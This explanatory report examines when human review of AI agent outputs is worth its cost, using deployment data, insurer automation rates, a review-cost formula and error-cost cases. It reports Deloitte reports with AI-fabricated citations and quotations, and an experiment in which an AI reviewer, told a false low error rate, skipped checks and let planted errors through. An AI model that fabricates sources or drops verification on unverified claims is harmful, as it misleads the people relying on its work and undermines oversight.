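There is fairly little evidence that users monitor agents closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns. Many interruptions happen for reasons other than a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, while in 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they step in with context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

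The comparison between new and experienced users also has a selection problem. The auto-approval data include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start.

Anthropic says these habits may not carry over to documents, because a programmer can run the code, compare it with the previous version and review it before release, while checking an output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort or the same expertise as producing it. A programmer in an interactive session is also often at the keyboard while the agent works, whereas an invoice agent may go through a mailbox at night. If a company turns off advance approval for that agent, nobody is there to interrupt it, and the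 result is straight-through processing.

An agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex coding tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic. An invoice agent that stops when it finds a mismatch would similarly prompt a human review, but only for problems it detects.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). In an invoice workflow, a manager setting the payment rules would be planning, while a misread quantity or a payment to the wrong account would be an execution error. The study excludes non-interactive use, which would include overnight invoice processing.

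In February, Anthropic advised policymakers against requiring approval of every action an agent takes, arguing that this creates friction without necessarily making them safer. It may be right, but it sells agents and so has an interest in the answer. Its data describe how people supervise agents, but don't compare how many errors went uncaught with advance approval and with monitoring.

### A document deployment, field by field

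*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system much closer to an invoice workflow. A Portuguese programme that reimburses citizens for energy-saving home improvements, such as new windows or solar panels, received about 80,000 applications with an average of eleven supporting documents each. Reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items for each application.

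The system uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract details such as the buyer's name and the invoice total from the documents, then compares them with what the applicant entered on the form. It marks matching items as needing no verification and flags the rest for a manual check. About 10% of the documents were in unsupported formats, and the system referred those to reviewers to handle by hand. It only made recommendations, so people kept the final decision.

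The researchers evaluated the system on 200 applications, spread evenly across the types of home improvement, and assessed about 7,000 field checks. On average, 76% needed no manual validation. This figure is an estimate of how much checking reviewers could safely skip, not a record of what they did. It is also not an accuracy rate, because it includes outputs that were obviously wrong, such as those with a misplaced digit.

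The paper also reports 88% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the 76%. The researchers' definition implies that correct outputs need no manual validation, so the share of outputs that need none should be at least 88%. They may have averaged over sections of the form for one figure and over individual fields for the other, but they don't explain the difference.

The researchers sorted the errors into four types:

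- **Minor errors** are mistakes that a reviewer can recognise and correct immediately, such as misspellings, wrong capitalisation or false alerts.
- **False negatives** are items that the system flags although nothing is wrong. They cost reviewers time.
- **False positives** are real discrepancies that the system fails to flag.
- **Reading errors** occur when the model can't read or process a file.

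False positives matter most for escaped errors, because the system indicates that no review is needed. Marques and colleagues call them rare, but with 35 field checks per application, as in the test, the whole programme would involve 2.8 million checks. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean seven cases in the test and 2,800 in the programme. The team also chose its model to minimise false negatives, which add to reviewers' workload, and a system that flags less readily can miss more errors.

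The 76% is a share of fields, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of applications could skip human review. If the remaining 24% of fields were scattered at random, about one application in 15,000 would have no field that needed checking. Difficult fields probably cluster in badly scanned applications, so more applications than that could skip review, but most would still need a reviewer.

This helps explain why reviewers' productivity rose by only about 20%. They also had other tasks, and some lost confidence in the tool after seeing errors, most of them minor. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4% after the system arrived, which the researchers take as a sign of fewer human mistakes. However, the system arrived partway through the evaluation, so reviewers' growing experience or a different mix of applications could also have contributed.

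The same team deployed a second system, in which GPT-4o drafts summaries for reviewers of applications from companies seeking money to expand abroad. These applications run to more than 50 pages. On 50 past applications that people had summarised without AI, the similarity between the model's summary and the reviewer's was 0.77 out of a maximum of 1. On 11 new applications, where reviewers were given the draft, it was 0.99. Marques and colleagues present this as better alignment and more standardised work. It could equally mean that reviewers kept the draft almost unchanged, either because it was good or because they barely read it, and a log would count the summaries as human-reviewed in both cases.

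### Straight-through rates at insurers

The US insurer Lemonade states in its *2025 Form 10-K*, an annual filing with the securities regulator, that roughly 55% of its claims were automated from start to finish as of 31 December 2025. Its claims bot took the first report of a loss in 96% of cases, and passed claims to human specialists if it wasn't authorised to settle them or if they raised concerns. Either percentage could be reported as the share of claims handled by AI, but the 96% includes claims that were passed to people.

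MSIG Singapore (2026) reports in a press release that its system automatically approves and pays 20% of travel claims within 48 hours, a much lower rate than Lemonade's. The difference doesn't show that MSIG's software is worse, because travel claims may need more supporting documents than, say, a claim for a stolen phone, and the figure may leave out automated claims that took longer than 48 hours.

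The undated iTnews Asia article *AIA Group uses AI based solutions to improve customer experience* shows that even one company's automation rate depends heavily on how automation is defined. An executive of the life insurer AIA said that software assessed 98% of claims in Singapore, but that 60% went through with no human intervention. A person also took part in the other 38%. AIA's rate for outpatient claims in Thailand was 80%.

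The insurers reported all of these figures themselves. The percentages are shares of claims, not money, so software's share of the payouts could be much smaller if people handle the largest claims. The percentages also don't measure how many of the automated decisions were wrong.

A straight-through rate limits how high the verification rate before payment can be. At Lemonade, people can have checked at most about 45% of claims before settlement. The actual rate may be lower, because a specialist who takes over a claim may decide it from scratch instead of checking the bot's work.

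## When a review step is worth its cost

An insurer that pays half its claims without human review may be saving or losing money, depending on how often the software is wrong, what an error costs, what a review costs, and how often a claim is still wrong after review. A common argument for reviewing everything is that a check costs a few dollars and a wrong payment can cost thousands. This asymmetry argument is often right, but it ignores how rarely the software may be wrong and how often a reviewer may miss the error.

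### The review rule

Lonkar compares the two options for a single field, and the same comparison works for a whole invoice or claim. It needs four quantities:

- *q* is the probability that the AI's output is correct.
- *L* is the loss from an error.
- *c* is the cost of a review.
- *r* is the probability that the output is still wrong after review.

If the company accepts the output without review, it loses *L* with probability 1 − *q*. Its expected loss, meaning the average over many similar items, is (1 − *q*)*L*. If it reviews the output, it pays *c* every time and still loses *L* with probability *r*, which comes to *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore cheaper when

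*c* + *rL* < (1 − *q*)*L*.

Dividing both sides by *L* and rearranging gives

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

Review is worth its cost only if it lowers the software's error rate by more than *c*/*L*, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs at least as much as the error it might prevent, it never saves money, even when the output is certain to be wrong.

Here *q* is the real probability that the output is correct. A confidence score is only an estimate of *q*, so a company that applies the rule to an inflated score will review too little.

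### From rejected characters to AI agents

The reasoning long predates language models and began with machines that read print. Chow treated reading worn or badly printed characters as a statistical decision in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957). The designer assigns weights in advance to the consequences of the machine's decisions, and the machine minimises the expected loss. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for rejecting a character instead of guessing it, and showed how the rejection rate relates to the error rate.

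*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule in modern notation. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so the machine should answer whether its probability is 88% or 96%. This is Lonkar's rule with *L* = 1 and a reviewer who makes no mistakes. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice.

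Garris and Wilson (1992), in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, described a system at the US standards agency NIST that read hand-printed forms and rejected ambiguous characters, which a person then had to type. Rejecting more characters reduced the errors that entered the database but created more of the hand-keying that the system was supposed to replace. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey later research and describe the same trade-off. A model can become more accurate by answering only the easy cases, so its accuracy means little unless one also knows how many cases it answered.

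Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to rejecting an item, no matter who handles it afterwards. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes how later researchers dropped this assumption. Those researchers' approach, called learning to defer, also estimates how likely the person is to be right, and hands over a case only if the person is likely to do better than the model. The *r* in Lonkar's formula has a similar purpose.

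*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the simpler version to language models, using it to decide whether to release an AI answer or send it to a person. If there is a 30% chance that the answer is faulty, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss from a faulty answer, but not when it costs 40%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for agents. If a wrong action costs four times as much as asking a person, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right.

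The researchers also tested eight models without telling them the costs of errors and escalations. For each model, they estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its decisions. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, while two models would have escalated at least half even if they were always right. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as an escalation and let it reason for longer, the share of its choices that minimised cost rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Newer models may do better, but if a company lets an agent decide when to ask for help without telling it what errors cost, the company has not chosen the threshold the agent uses.

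### One invoice with three possible losses

Suppose a clerk's review costs $2 per invoice, and 0.2% of invoices are still wrong afterwards. The threshold then depends on the loss from an error:

| Loss from an error (*L*) | Cost of review as a share of the loss (*c*/*L*) | Error rate after review (*r*) | Review pays when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 10% | 0.2% | 89.8% |
| $500 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
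| $50,000 | 0.004% | 0.2% | about 99.8% |

Suppose there is a 98% chance that the software has read an invoice correctly. If an error would cost $500, accepting the invoice without review costs $10 on average. Reviewing it costs $3 on average, with $2 going to the clerk and $1 to errors that remain after review. If an error would cost only $20, accepting the invoice costs 40 cents on average and reviewing it costs $2.04. The company should therefore review only the $500 case, even though the software is equally confident in both.

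When an error would cost $50,000, the price of the review hardly matters. Even a free review would raise the threshold only from 99.796% to 99.8%. A reviewed invoice still costs the company $102 on average, $100 of it from errors that remain after review, so the company would do better to pay for a more careful review. If a $20 check halved the remaining error rate to 0.1%, the average cost would fall to $70. On the invoice with a $500 loss, the same check would raise the average cost from $3 to $20.50.

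With these figures, the price of review and the reviewer's own errors affect the threshold equally at a loss of $1,000. The price has more influence when the loss is smaller, and the errors have more when it is larger.

A single invoice can also need two confidence thresholds for review, because the cost of an error may depend on what the AI decided. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that one threshold can't account for this difference. If wrongly paying an invoice costs $500 and wrongly holding it costs $20 in late fees and staff time, the company should review decisions to pay when confidence is below 99.4%, and decisions to hold only when it is below 89.8%. A single threshold of 99.4% would send clerks many holds that aren't worth reviewing.

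### A reviewer who only catches errors

Under Lonkar's rule, the company should pay an invoice without review if the software is 99.9% likely to be right, even though an error would cost $50,000. Review would raise the share of wrong invoices from 0.1% to 0.2%, which can happen only if reviewers sometimes change a correct value to a wrong one.

This is plausible when a clerk retypes the value from the page, since she is about as likely to mistype it whether the software was right or wrong. A clerk who compares the software's value with the page and changes it only if they differ will probably replace fewer correct values with wrong ones, so a different calculation suits her case better.

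Let *p* be the software's error rate (1 − *q*), and let *d* be the reviewer's catch rate. If she introduces no errors, *p*(1 − *d*) of the items are still wrong after review. Accepting costs *pL*, and reviewing costs *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Review therefore pays when

*p* > *c*/(*dL*).

If a review costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $500, review is worth paying for once the software's error rate exceeds 0.57%, assuming the reviewer catches 70% of errors. If she catches only 30%, the threshold rises to 1.33%, because each review still costs $2 but prevents fewer errors.

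Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reach a threshold of the same form: the cost of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the loss. They also let the length of the review vary. The reviewer skips items below the threshold. Above it, each doubling of the risk justifies the same number of extra minutes, because a reviewer finds the obvious errors first and each further minute catches fewer.

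The two forms of the rule can lead to opposite decisions when errors are expensive. If an error costs $50,000 and the software is wrong 0.1% of the time, accepting an invoice without review costs $50 on average. Reviewing it costs $102 under Lonkar's assumptions, but $17 if the reviewer catches 70% of errors and introduces none.

One formula covers both cases. If the reviewer also spoils a share *f* of the correct values, review pays when

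*p* > (*c*/*L* + *f*)/(*d* + *f*).

Setting *f* to zero gives the second form of the rule, and setting *f* = *r* and *d* = 1 − *r* gives Lonkar's. When errors are expensive, even a small *f* raises the threshold considerably. With a $50,000 loss and a 70% catch rate, the threshold error rate is about 0.006% when *f* is zero, but 0.15% when the reviewer spoils one correct value in a thousand. A company that handles documents where errors are expensive therefore needs to know how often its reviewers change correct values to wrong ones.

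Missed errors limit the benefit of review even if the reviewer introduces no new ones. If 1% of invoices contain an error and each uncaught error loses $50,000, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors reduces the average cost per invoice from $500 to $152. Missed errors account for $150 of the remaining cost, and the reviewer's time accounts for $2.

### Where the asymmetry argument fails

The simplest case is a large number of low-value items. Suppose a company processes 100,000 expense receipts a year, the software reads 98% of them correctly, and each error costs $20. Reviewing every receipt would cost $200,000, or $2 each, plus $4,000 for the errors that remain. Accepting them all without review would leave 2,000 errors, which would cost $40,000. The checks would cost five times as much as the errors, though a manager who sees 2,000 wrong receipts in a year may well want to start checking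 them.

Delay can also make review too expensive, because *c* includes losses from waiting as well as the clerk's wages. If an invoice waits two days for review and the company loses an $8 discount for early payment, the review costs $10 rather than $2. At a $500 loss, the threshold falls from 99.4% to 97.8%. For a patient waiting for a referral or a family waiting for an insurance payment, the harm from the delay could far outweigh the cost of the reviewer's time.

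Reviewing one item also delays everything behind it in the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo model this effect and find that a busy team should check less. In one of their numerical examples, risky drafts become more common, so the queue grows and each minute of review delays more work. The error risk above which a draft is reviewed then rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, and reviewers let more doubtful drafts through just when more drafts are wrong. Busy periods are often difficult ones too, such as the end of a financial quarter. These results come from a mathematical model of reviewers who minimise total cost, not from observations of real ones, but they show that review rates can fall for reasons other than laziness.

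Under the same model, a team can cut review too far, because escaped errors often come back to that team. In another example, a task takes one hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour of review, plus a long repair in the 15% of cases where an error escapes, for an average of 0.85 hours. The average is shorter, but tasks wait longer than under manual work unless the team is already close to capacity, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. A company that counts only the money paid out in error, and not repair hours, will set *L* too low.

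Even a cheap review may not be worth its cost if the reviewer catches few errors. If a reviewer catches 5% of errors, a $2 review of an invoice on which an error would cost $500 pays for itself only if the software is wrong more than 8% of the time. Below that error rate, having the reviewer check more invoices wastes more money.

*L* needs to be worked out more carefully when errors are reversible. Suppose the software pays a $5,000 invoice twice. If the supplier always returns the money and recovering it takes $30 of staff time, the loss is $30 and review pays only below 93.1% confidence. But if one supplier in ten never returns the money, the average loss is $530 and the threshold returns to about 99.4%. An error that a company can usually reverse may therefore justify nearly as much review as one that costs $500 every time.

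Some losses have no obvious dollar value, such as a missed deadline that loses a client's case or a wrong dose in a medical note. Review is no less worthwhile in these cases, but the rule lacks one of its inputs. Lonkar advises using monetary estimates only where there is evidence for them. Otherwise, an organisation should sort errors by severity and set a maximum rate for each critical kind, such as wrong amounts, identifiers or currencies. Good results on other fields cannot compensate for exceeding one of these limits. If no confidence threshold keeps errors within the limits and reviews within the staff's capacity, the system does not qualify for unreviewed use. The organisation must not relax the limits after seeing the test results.

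An organisation can set such limits without putting a price on the harm, but choosing them is still a judgement about what review is worth. For example, an organisation that tolerates one wrong dose in 10,000 notes but not one in 1,000 has made that judgement without writing down a value for *L*.

Sometimes a rough estimate of the loss is enough. Under Lonkar's form of the rule, with 0.2% of items still wrong after review, the threshold can't rise above 99.8% however large the loss is. If an error would cost at least $50,000, raising the estimate to $1 million won't change the decision. Under the second form, the higher estimate could change it, because the threshold keeps falling in proportion as the loss grows.

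### Rare disasters and repeated errors

*L* is an average, and a few very large losses can account for most of it. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 invoice errors cost $100 each, and the other one sends $400,000 to a criminal's bank account. The average loss is about $500. A company that estimates *L* from its last 100 errors has a 90% chance of seeing only $100 errors. If that happens, it will set *L* at $100 and stop reviewing at 97.8% confidence instead of 99.4%.

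Expected loss also treats one error of $400,000 as equal to 4,000 errors of $100. A large company can reasonably do the same, but a small company that would go bankrupt from a $400,000 error should pay more to avoid it than the expected-loss rule would justify.

If nearly all the disasters involve changed bank details, the company can require a person to confirm every change and use the lower threshold for everything else, which costs less than reviewing every invoice more strictly. Microsoft's block on new supplier records serves a similar purpose.

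Software errors also tend to repeat. Software that misreads a supplier's new invoice layout will probably do so every time, whereas a tired clerk may misread one invoice and get the next one right. As Lonkar states it, the review rule treats each item separately, but he lists correlated errors among the complications that a practical version may have to include.

When software can repeat the same error across many documents, early reviews are worth more than later ones. Suppose a supplier that sends 3,000 invoices a year changes its layout, and there is a 1% chance that the software will misread all of them, at a cost of $20 each. The expected loss for the year is $600, and reviewing the first five invoices costs $10. If the clerk notices the problem and someone corrects the software, those five reviews prevent almost the whole loss. Judging each invoice separately would miss this benefit,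 because a review costs $2 and the expected loss per invoice is only 20 cents. Once the software has read a thousand invoices correctly, another review would reveal very little.

This benefit depends on someone acting on what the clerk finds. If she corrects the value on her screen and nobody changes the software, she will have to correct the other 2,995 invoices too.

### When there are more items than reviewers can check

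The rule may send more items to review than the staff can handle. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a review percentage is not a usable policy until someone converts it into a number of cases. For example, a 3% review rate means six reviews a day for a company that receives 200 invoices daily, and 1,200 for one that receives 40,000. At three minutes each, 1,200 reviews take 60 hours.

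*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends naming the person responsible for each decision, because otherwise an escalated item can sit in a queue with nobody to settle it.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* proves that if reviewers have time for only a fixed number of items, the company should give them the items with the largest expected savings and leave out any whose review would cost more than it saves. These are not always the items most likely to be wrong. Suppose one invoice has a 10% chance of an error that would cost $50, and another has a 1% chance of an error that would cost $5,000. With a 70% catch rate and a $2 review, checking the first saves a net $1.50 on average and checking the second saves $33, but a queue sorted by confidence alone would put the first invoice ahead of the second.

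Each additional review in such a queue saves no more than the one before. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) finds the same pattern in Chow's work, where the first rejections remove the most error. A company that reviews nothing can therefore gain a lot from a small team, while one that already reviews half its documents may gain little by reviewing the rest.

A full queue also raises the real cost of each review, because checking one invoice means not checking another. If the clerks have time only for reviews that save at least $30 each, they have to skip one that would save $10, even though it would cost only $2 in clerk time. A company in this position should probably hire another clerk.

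Reviewers also differ in skill, and the best one can't check everything. Alves and colleagues simulated a team of nine fraud analysts with different strengths and limited workloads, then assigned cases to minimise the total cost of errors. On average, this reduced the cost by 8.4% compared with other methods. Because the analysts were simulated, the saving in a real department could be larger or smaller.

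### How little a clean record proves

A company may want to stop reviewing because its software has made no mistakes lately. Suppose clerks carefully check 300 randomly chosen invoices and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The clean record therefore rules out error rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. When a check finds no errors, dividing three by the number of items checked gives this upper limit approximately.

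Lonkar calculates that ruling out an error rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 items without an error. In the invoice example with a $500 loss, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 0.6%, and the company would need about 500 error-free invoices to show that its rate is that low. With a $50,000 loss and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and introduces none, it would need about 52,000, more than many companies receive in a year.

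The actual error rate is probably below the upper limit. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate it, gives 1 in 302, or about 0.33%, after 300 correct items. A company that cares only about average cost could use this estimate and stop reviewing the $500 invoices. One that wants to be fairly sure it isn't making an expensive mistake should use the upper limit and keep checking. Using the upper limit makes more sense when the loss is large or hard to reverse.

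These calculations also assume that the people checking the sample notice every error. If they catch only 70% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 1.4%, and if they catch 30%, with a rate of about 3.3%.

Repeated errors weaken the evidence further, so Lonkar warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent tests. In the extreme case, the software reads either all of a supplier's invoices correctly or none of them. If the 300 invoices came from 20 suppliers, the company has then run only 20 tests, and the software could still be misreading the invoices of up to about 14% of suppliers. The record also applies only to the system that produced it, so Lonkar recommends retesting after a change to the model, its instructions or the mix of documents.

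## What review costs and what escaped errors cost

The invoice examples used invented costs of $2 for a review and $500 for an error. Companies have some real figures for review costs, because staff hours are easy to count in principle. Real figures for error costs are much rarer, and most come from the few cases that became public.

### The hours people spend checking

Sapio Research surveyed 1,000 desk-based workers and 400 senior executives in the United States and Britain for Foxit, which sells PDF and document software. Foxit's *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026) gives these weekly averages:

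| Group | Time saved by AI | Time spent checking AI output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 4 h 36 min | 4 h 20 min | 16 min gained |
| Workers | 3 h 36 min | 3 h 50 min | 14 min lost |

Most respondents nevertheless felt more productive: 89% of the executives and 79% of the workers.

The last column of the table is much less reliable than the other two, because each entry is a small difference between two large guesses. The executives' gain disappears if they overstated their savings by 6%, as does the workers' loss if they overstated their checking time by the same percentage. People can misjudge their own speed by much more than that. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, notes that software developers in a trial by the research group METR misjudged the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

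The subtraction also assumes that respondents reported their savings before deducting checking time, but Foxit's announcement doesn't give the wording of the questions. If an executive had already deducted it, they would have gained the full 4 hours 36 minutes, and Foxit would have counted the checking twice. The conclusion that checking cancels out the savings suits Foxit, which argues that companies need better-integrated document software with a lighter "validation burden".

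Still, the survey suggests that checking takes substantial time. Even if the workers' estimate is an hour too high, they spend about 7% of a 40-hour week on it. But the review rule requires the cost of checking one item, and Foxit reports neither how many documents people checked nor how many errors they found. The number of errors matters because losing 14 minutes in a week is worthwhile if the checking stops a duplicate payment.

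Lijo estimates the cost of a single review using timings from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess an AI's attempt at it, or 27% as long. At $60 an hour, the review costs $109. If a mistake would cost $500, the review is worthwhile only when the output is wrong more than 22% of the time, even if the reviewer catches everything. Grading for a test may take longer than an ordinary check at work, so 109 minutes is only a rough guide.

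Review time also limits how much faster the whole job can get. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output, the work can go at most 3.7 times as fast as before, even if the model produces perfect drafts instantly. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure covers only the model's time. The timings date from 2025, but better models don't raise the limit unless people review less or faster.

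### Time saved and time moved

Lijo argues that studies mismeasure the time AI saves when the timing ends before anyone has dealt with the errors. He imagines two analysts who each need a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the AI's draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes.

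On what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, the second analyst saved 84 minutes and the first saved 56. He prefers a ledger view, which compares the two ways of working up to the point where someone uses the result. On that view, the second analyst's extra 28 minutes count as a saving only if dealing with the two wrong figures takes less than 28 minutes, no matter who does it.

He therefore wants studies to report both the minutes saved per task and the increase in the share of finished work that contains an error. Dividing the first by the second gives the break-even defect cost. If each extra error wastes more time than this on average, the tool wastes more time than it saves. For example, if AI saves 18 minutes per task but leaves three more errors per hundred finished tasks, the break-even cost is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours.

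Lijo applies this to a field experiment in which consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. Measured by time alone, they saved 11.5 minutes, or 30%. But they also gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the tool saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well solve the problem.

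Lijo also works out how long a reviewer should keep looking. His model resembles Bartolucci and Vivo's, with at most one error that matters in each draft. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to deal with if it escapes. Checking then pays when the draft's probability of being wrong exceeds

5/(600 − 10) = 0.85%.

At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer should check a draft for about 12 minutes. At 1%, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, because the shorter checks offset the model's lower error rate. A better model brings the escape rate below 0.85% only when its own error rate is below 0.85%. Making errors easier to find also lowers the escape rate. If showing the source next to each figure halves the search time, the escape rate falls by about half too. These exact results depend on the assumed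 shape of the search, and they weaken when Lijo tries other shapes.

In this model, underestimating the error rate loses more time than overestimating it. If the true rate is high enough, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra escaped errors are included. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses about seven minutes.

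### What happened when an AI reviewer got the wrong error rate

Lijo tested part of this with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. The model had to check briefs against companies' quarterly financial statements. Each brief gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong quarter. The model could look up one line of a statement at a time.

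The instructions specified 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours lost to each escaped error. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes, and it saves time on average when the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. This is the review rule for a reviewer who catches every error, an assumption that held here because nine lookups caught every planted error.

When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it mostly followed this arithmetic. At a 2% error rate, about three-quarters of the reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, just over half checked every figure, and at 10% and above, all of them did. Partial checks were rare, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors and three caught about half.

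He then planted errors in 30% of 40 briefs but told the reviewer the rate was 3%. It made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief than when it was told the true rate, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it made none. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the reviewer was told the true rate. Using the stated time values, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors.

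At a 3% error rate, skipping the check loses 18 minutes on average and doing it takes 27, so the reviewer's reasoning for skipping it was sound. Whenever it did look up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning didn't help much. When Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified in 26 of 40 reviews and then checked nothing. Errors remained in 17.5% of the briefs reviewed with this instruction.

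A company could make the same mistake by relying on an old error rate after its suppliers change their invoices. But the experiment tested only one AI model, and its instructions included the prices. Human reviewers rarely know such prices, and those who do may not make the calculation.

In the experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5, the smaller model that drafted the briefs, made no errors of its own in 140 of them. Having Sonnet check Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. The check improved nothing, because neither arrangement let an error through in the 20 cases Lijo compared.

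### What one flawed report cost

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on the computer system that automates its welfare penalties. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, wrote the report under a contract worth about A$440,000. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes citations to academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. A corrected version of the report disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. In *Apology* (2025), a letter to the head of the department, Deloitte's Australian chief executive accepted that staff had not followed the appropriate review and oversight processes.

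Deloitte's direct loss was a refund of A$97,587, according to Finance Department evidence at a Senate hearing described in The Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The employment department confirmed to CFO Dive that the refund exceeded A$97,000. The refund was 22% of the contract. The department kept the substance of the review, so the refund is roughly what the two sides settled on for the defects, and it may be more or less than the harm they caused.

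Deloitte also had to go through the report again and issue a new version, and officials had to answer questions about it in the Senate. Nobody has published how many hours this took. Outsiders did some of the work too, including Chris Rudge, the Sydney University academic who found the errors.

The A$97,587 that Deloitte returned was the last instalment of its fee. It was not a penalty, which is a further sum that a court or regulator imposes, such as a fine or the sanctions some lawyers have received for invented citations.

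The damage to Deloitte's reputation could be the largest cost, but it has no dollar figure. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the Finance Department was reviewing the firm's listing as an approved government supplier. Losing that listing would probably cost Deloitte far more than the refund.

Suppose a proper check of the citations would have cost A$16,000 (80 hours at A$200 an hour) and caught every invented source. If the refund were the only loss, the check would save money if more than about one in six such reports would otherwise lead to a refund of this size (16,000/97,587 = 16%). If the full loss, including future contracts, were A$2 million, the threshold would fall to one in 125. The case for checking therefore depends mostly on losses beyond the refund, which nobody has measured.

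A second Australian case shows that the size of a numerical error is a poor guide to the loss it causes. The government of Western Australia paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of merging three universities, and the firm used AI to gather and summarise research and to proofread. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes references to sources that don't exist and a total of A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. The government wants a refund, but says it has been assured that the errors don't affect the study's findings. If so, the A$260 million discrepancy cost little beyond the fee and the corrections, though the loss could have been far larger if a minister had used the wrong total to budget for the merger.

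It can also be unclear whether AI caused an error. In *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*, Cross (2026) reports that Wellington's mayor, Andrew Little, claimed AI wrote large parts of a $435,000 report for the city council. The errors included double-counted staff and expenses overstated by $21.5 million. People also make such errors, so measuring what AI added to the loss would require knowing how many consultants make without it. For this reason, Lijo wants studies to audit work done with and without AI. Deloitte had not offered Wellington a refund, so there is no recorded direct loss to the firm in that case.

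### What executives say they lost

Surveys of losses cover many more companies but give much vaguer figures. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Of these companies, 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses above $1 million. EY puts the average loss at $4.4 million. Infosys' *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* reports an average loss of about $800,000 over two years, based on a survey of 1,500 executives.

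Differences in scope could explain much of that gap. EY surveyed only very large companies, and the most common risks on its list were breaches of AI regulations, harm to sustainability goals and biased outputs. Infosys counted lost revenue and higher costs but not losses from legal fines or reputational damage, even though half its respondents had experienced legal or reputational harm. Both companies sell services to businesses that are adopting AI, and EY used its announcement to argue for stronger controls. Neither survey counted the errors behind the losses, so we can't calculate an average loss per error from either one. Zapier's survey, in which 38% of executives reported harm from unreviewed AI work, has the same limitation.

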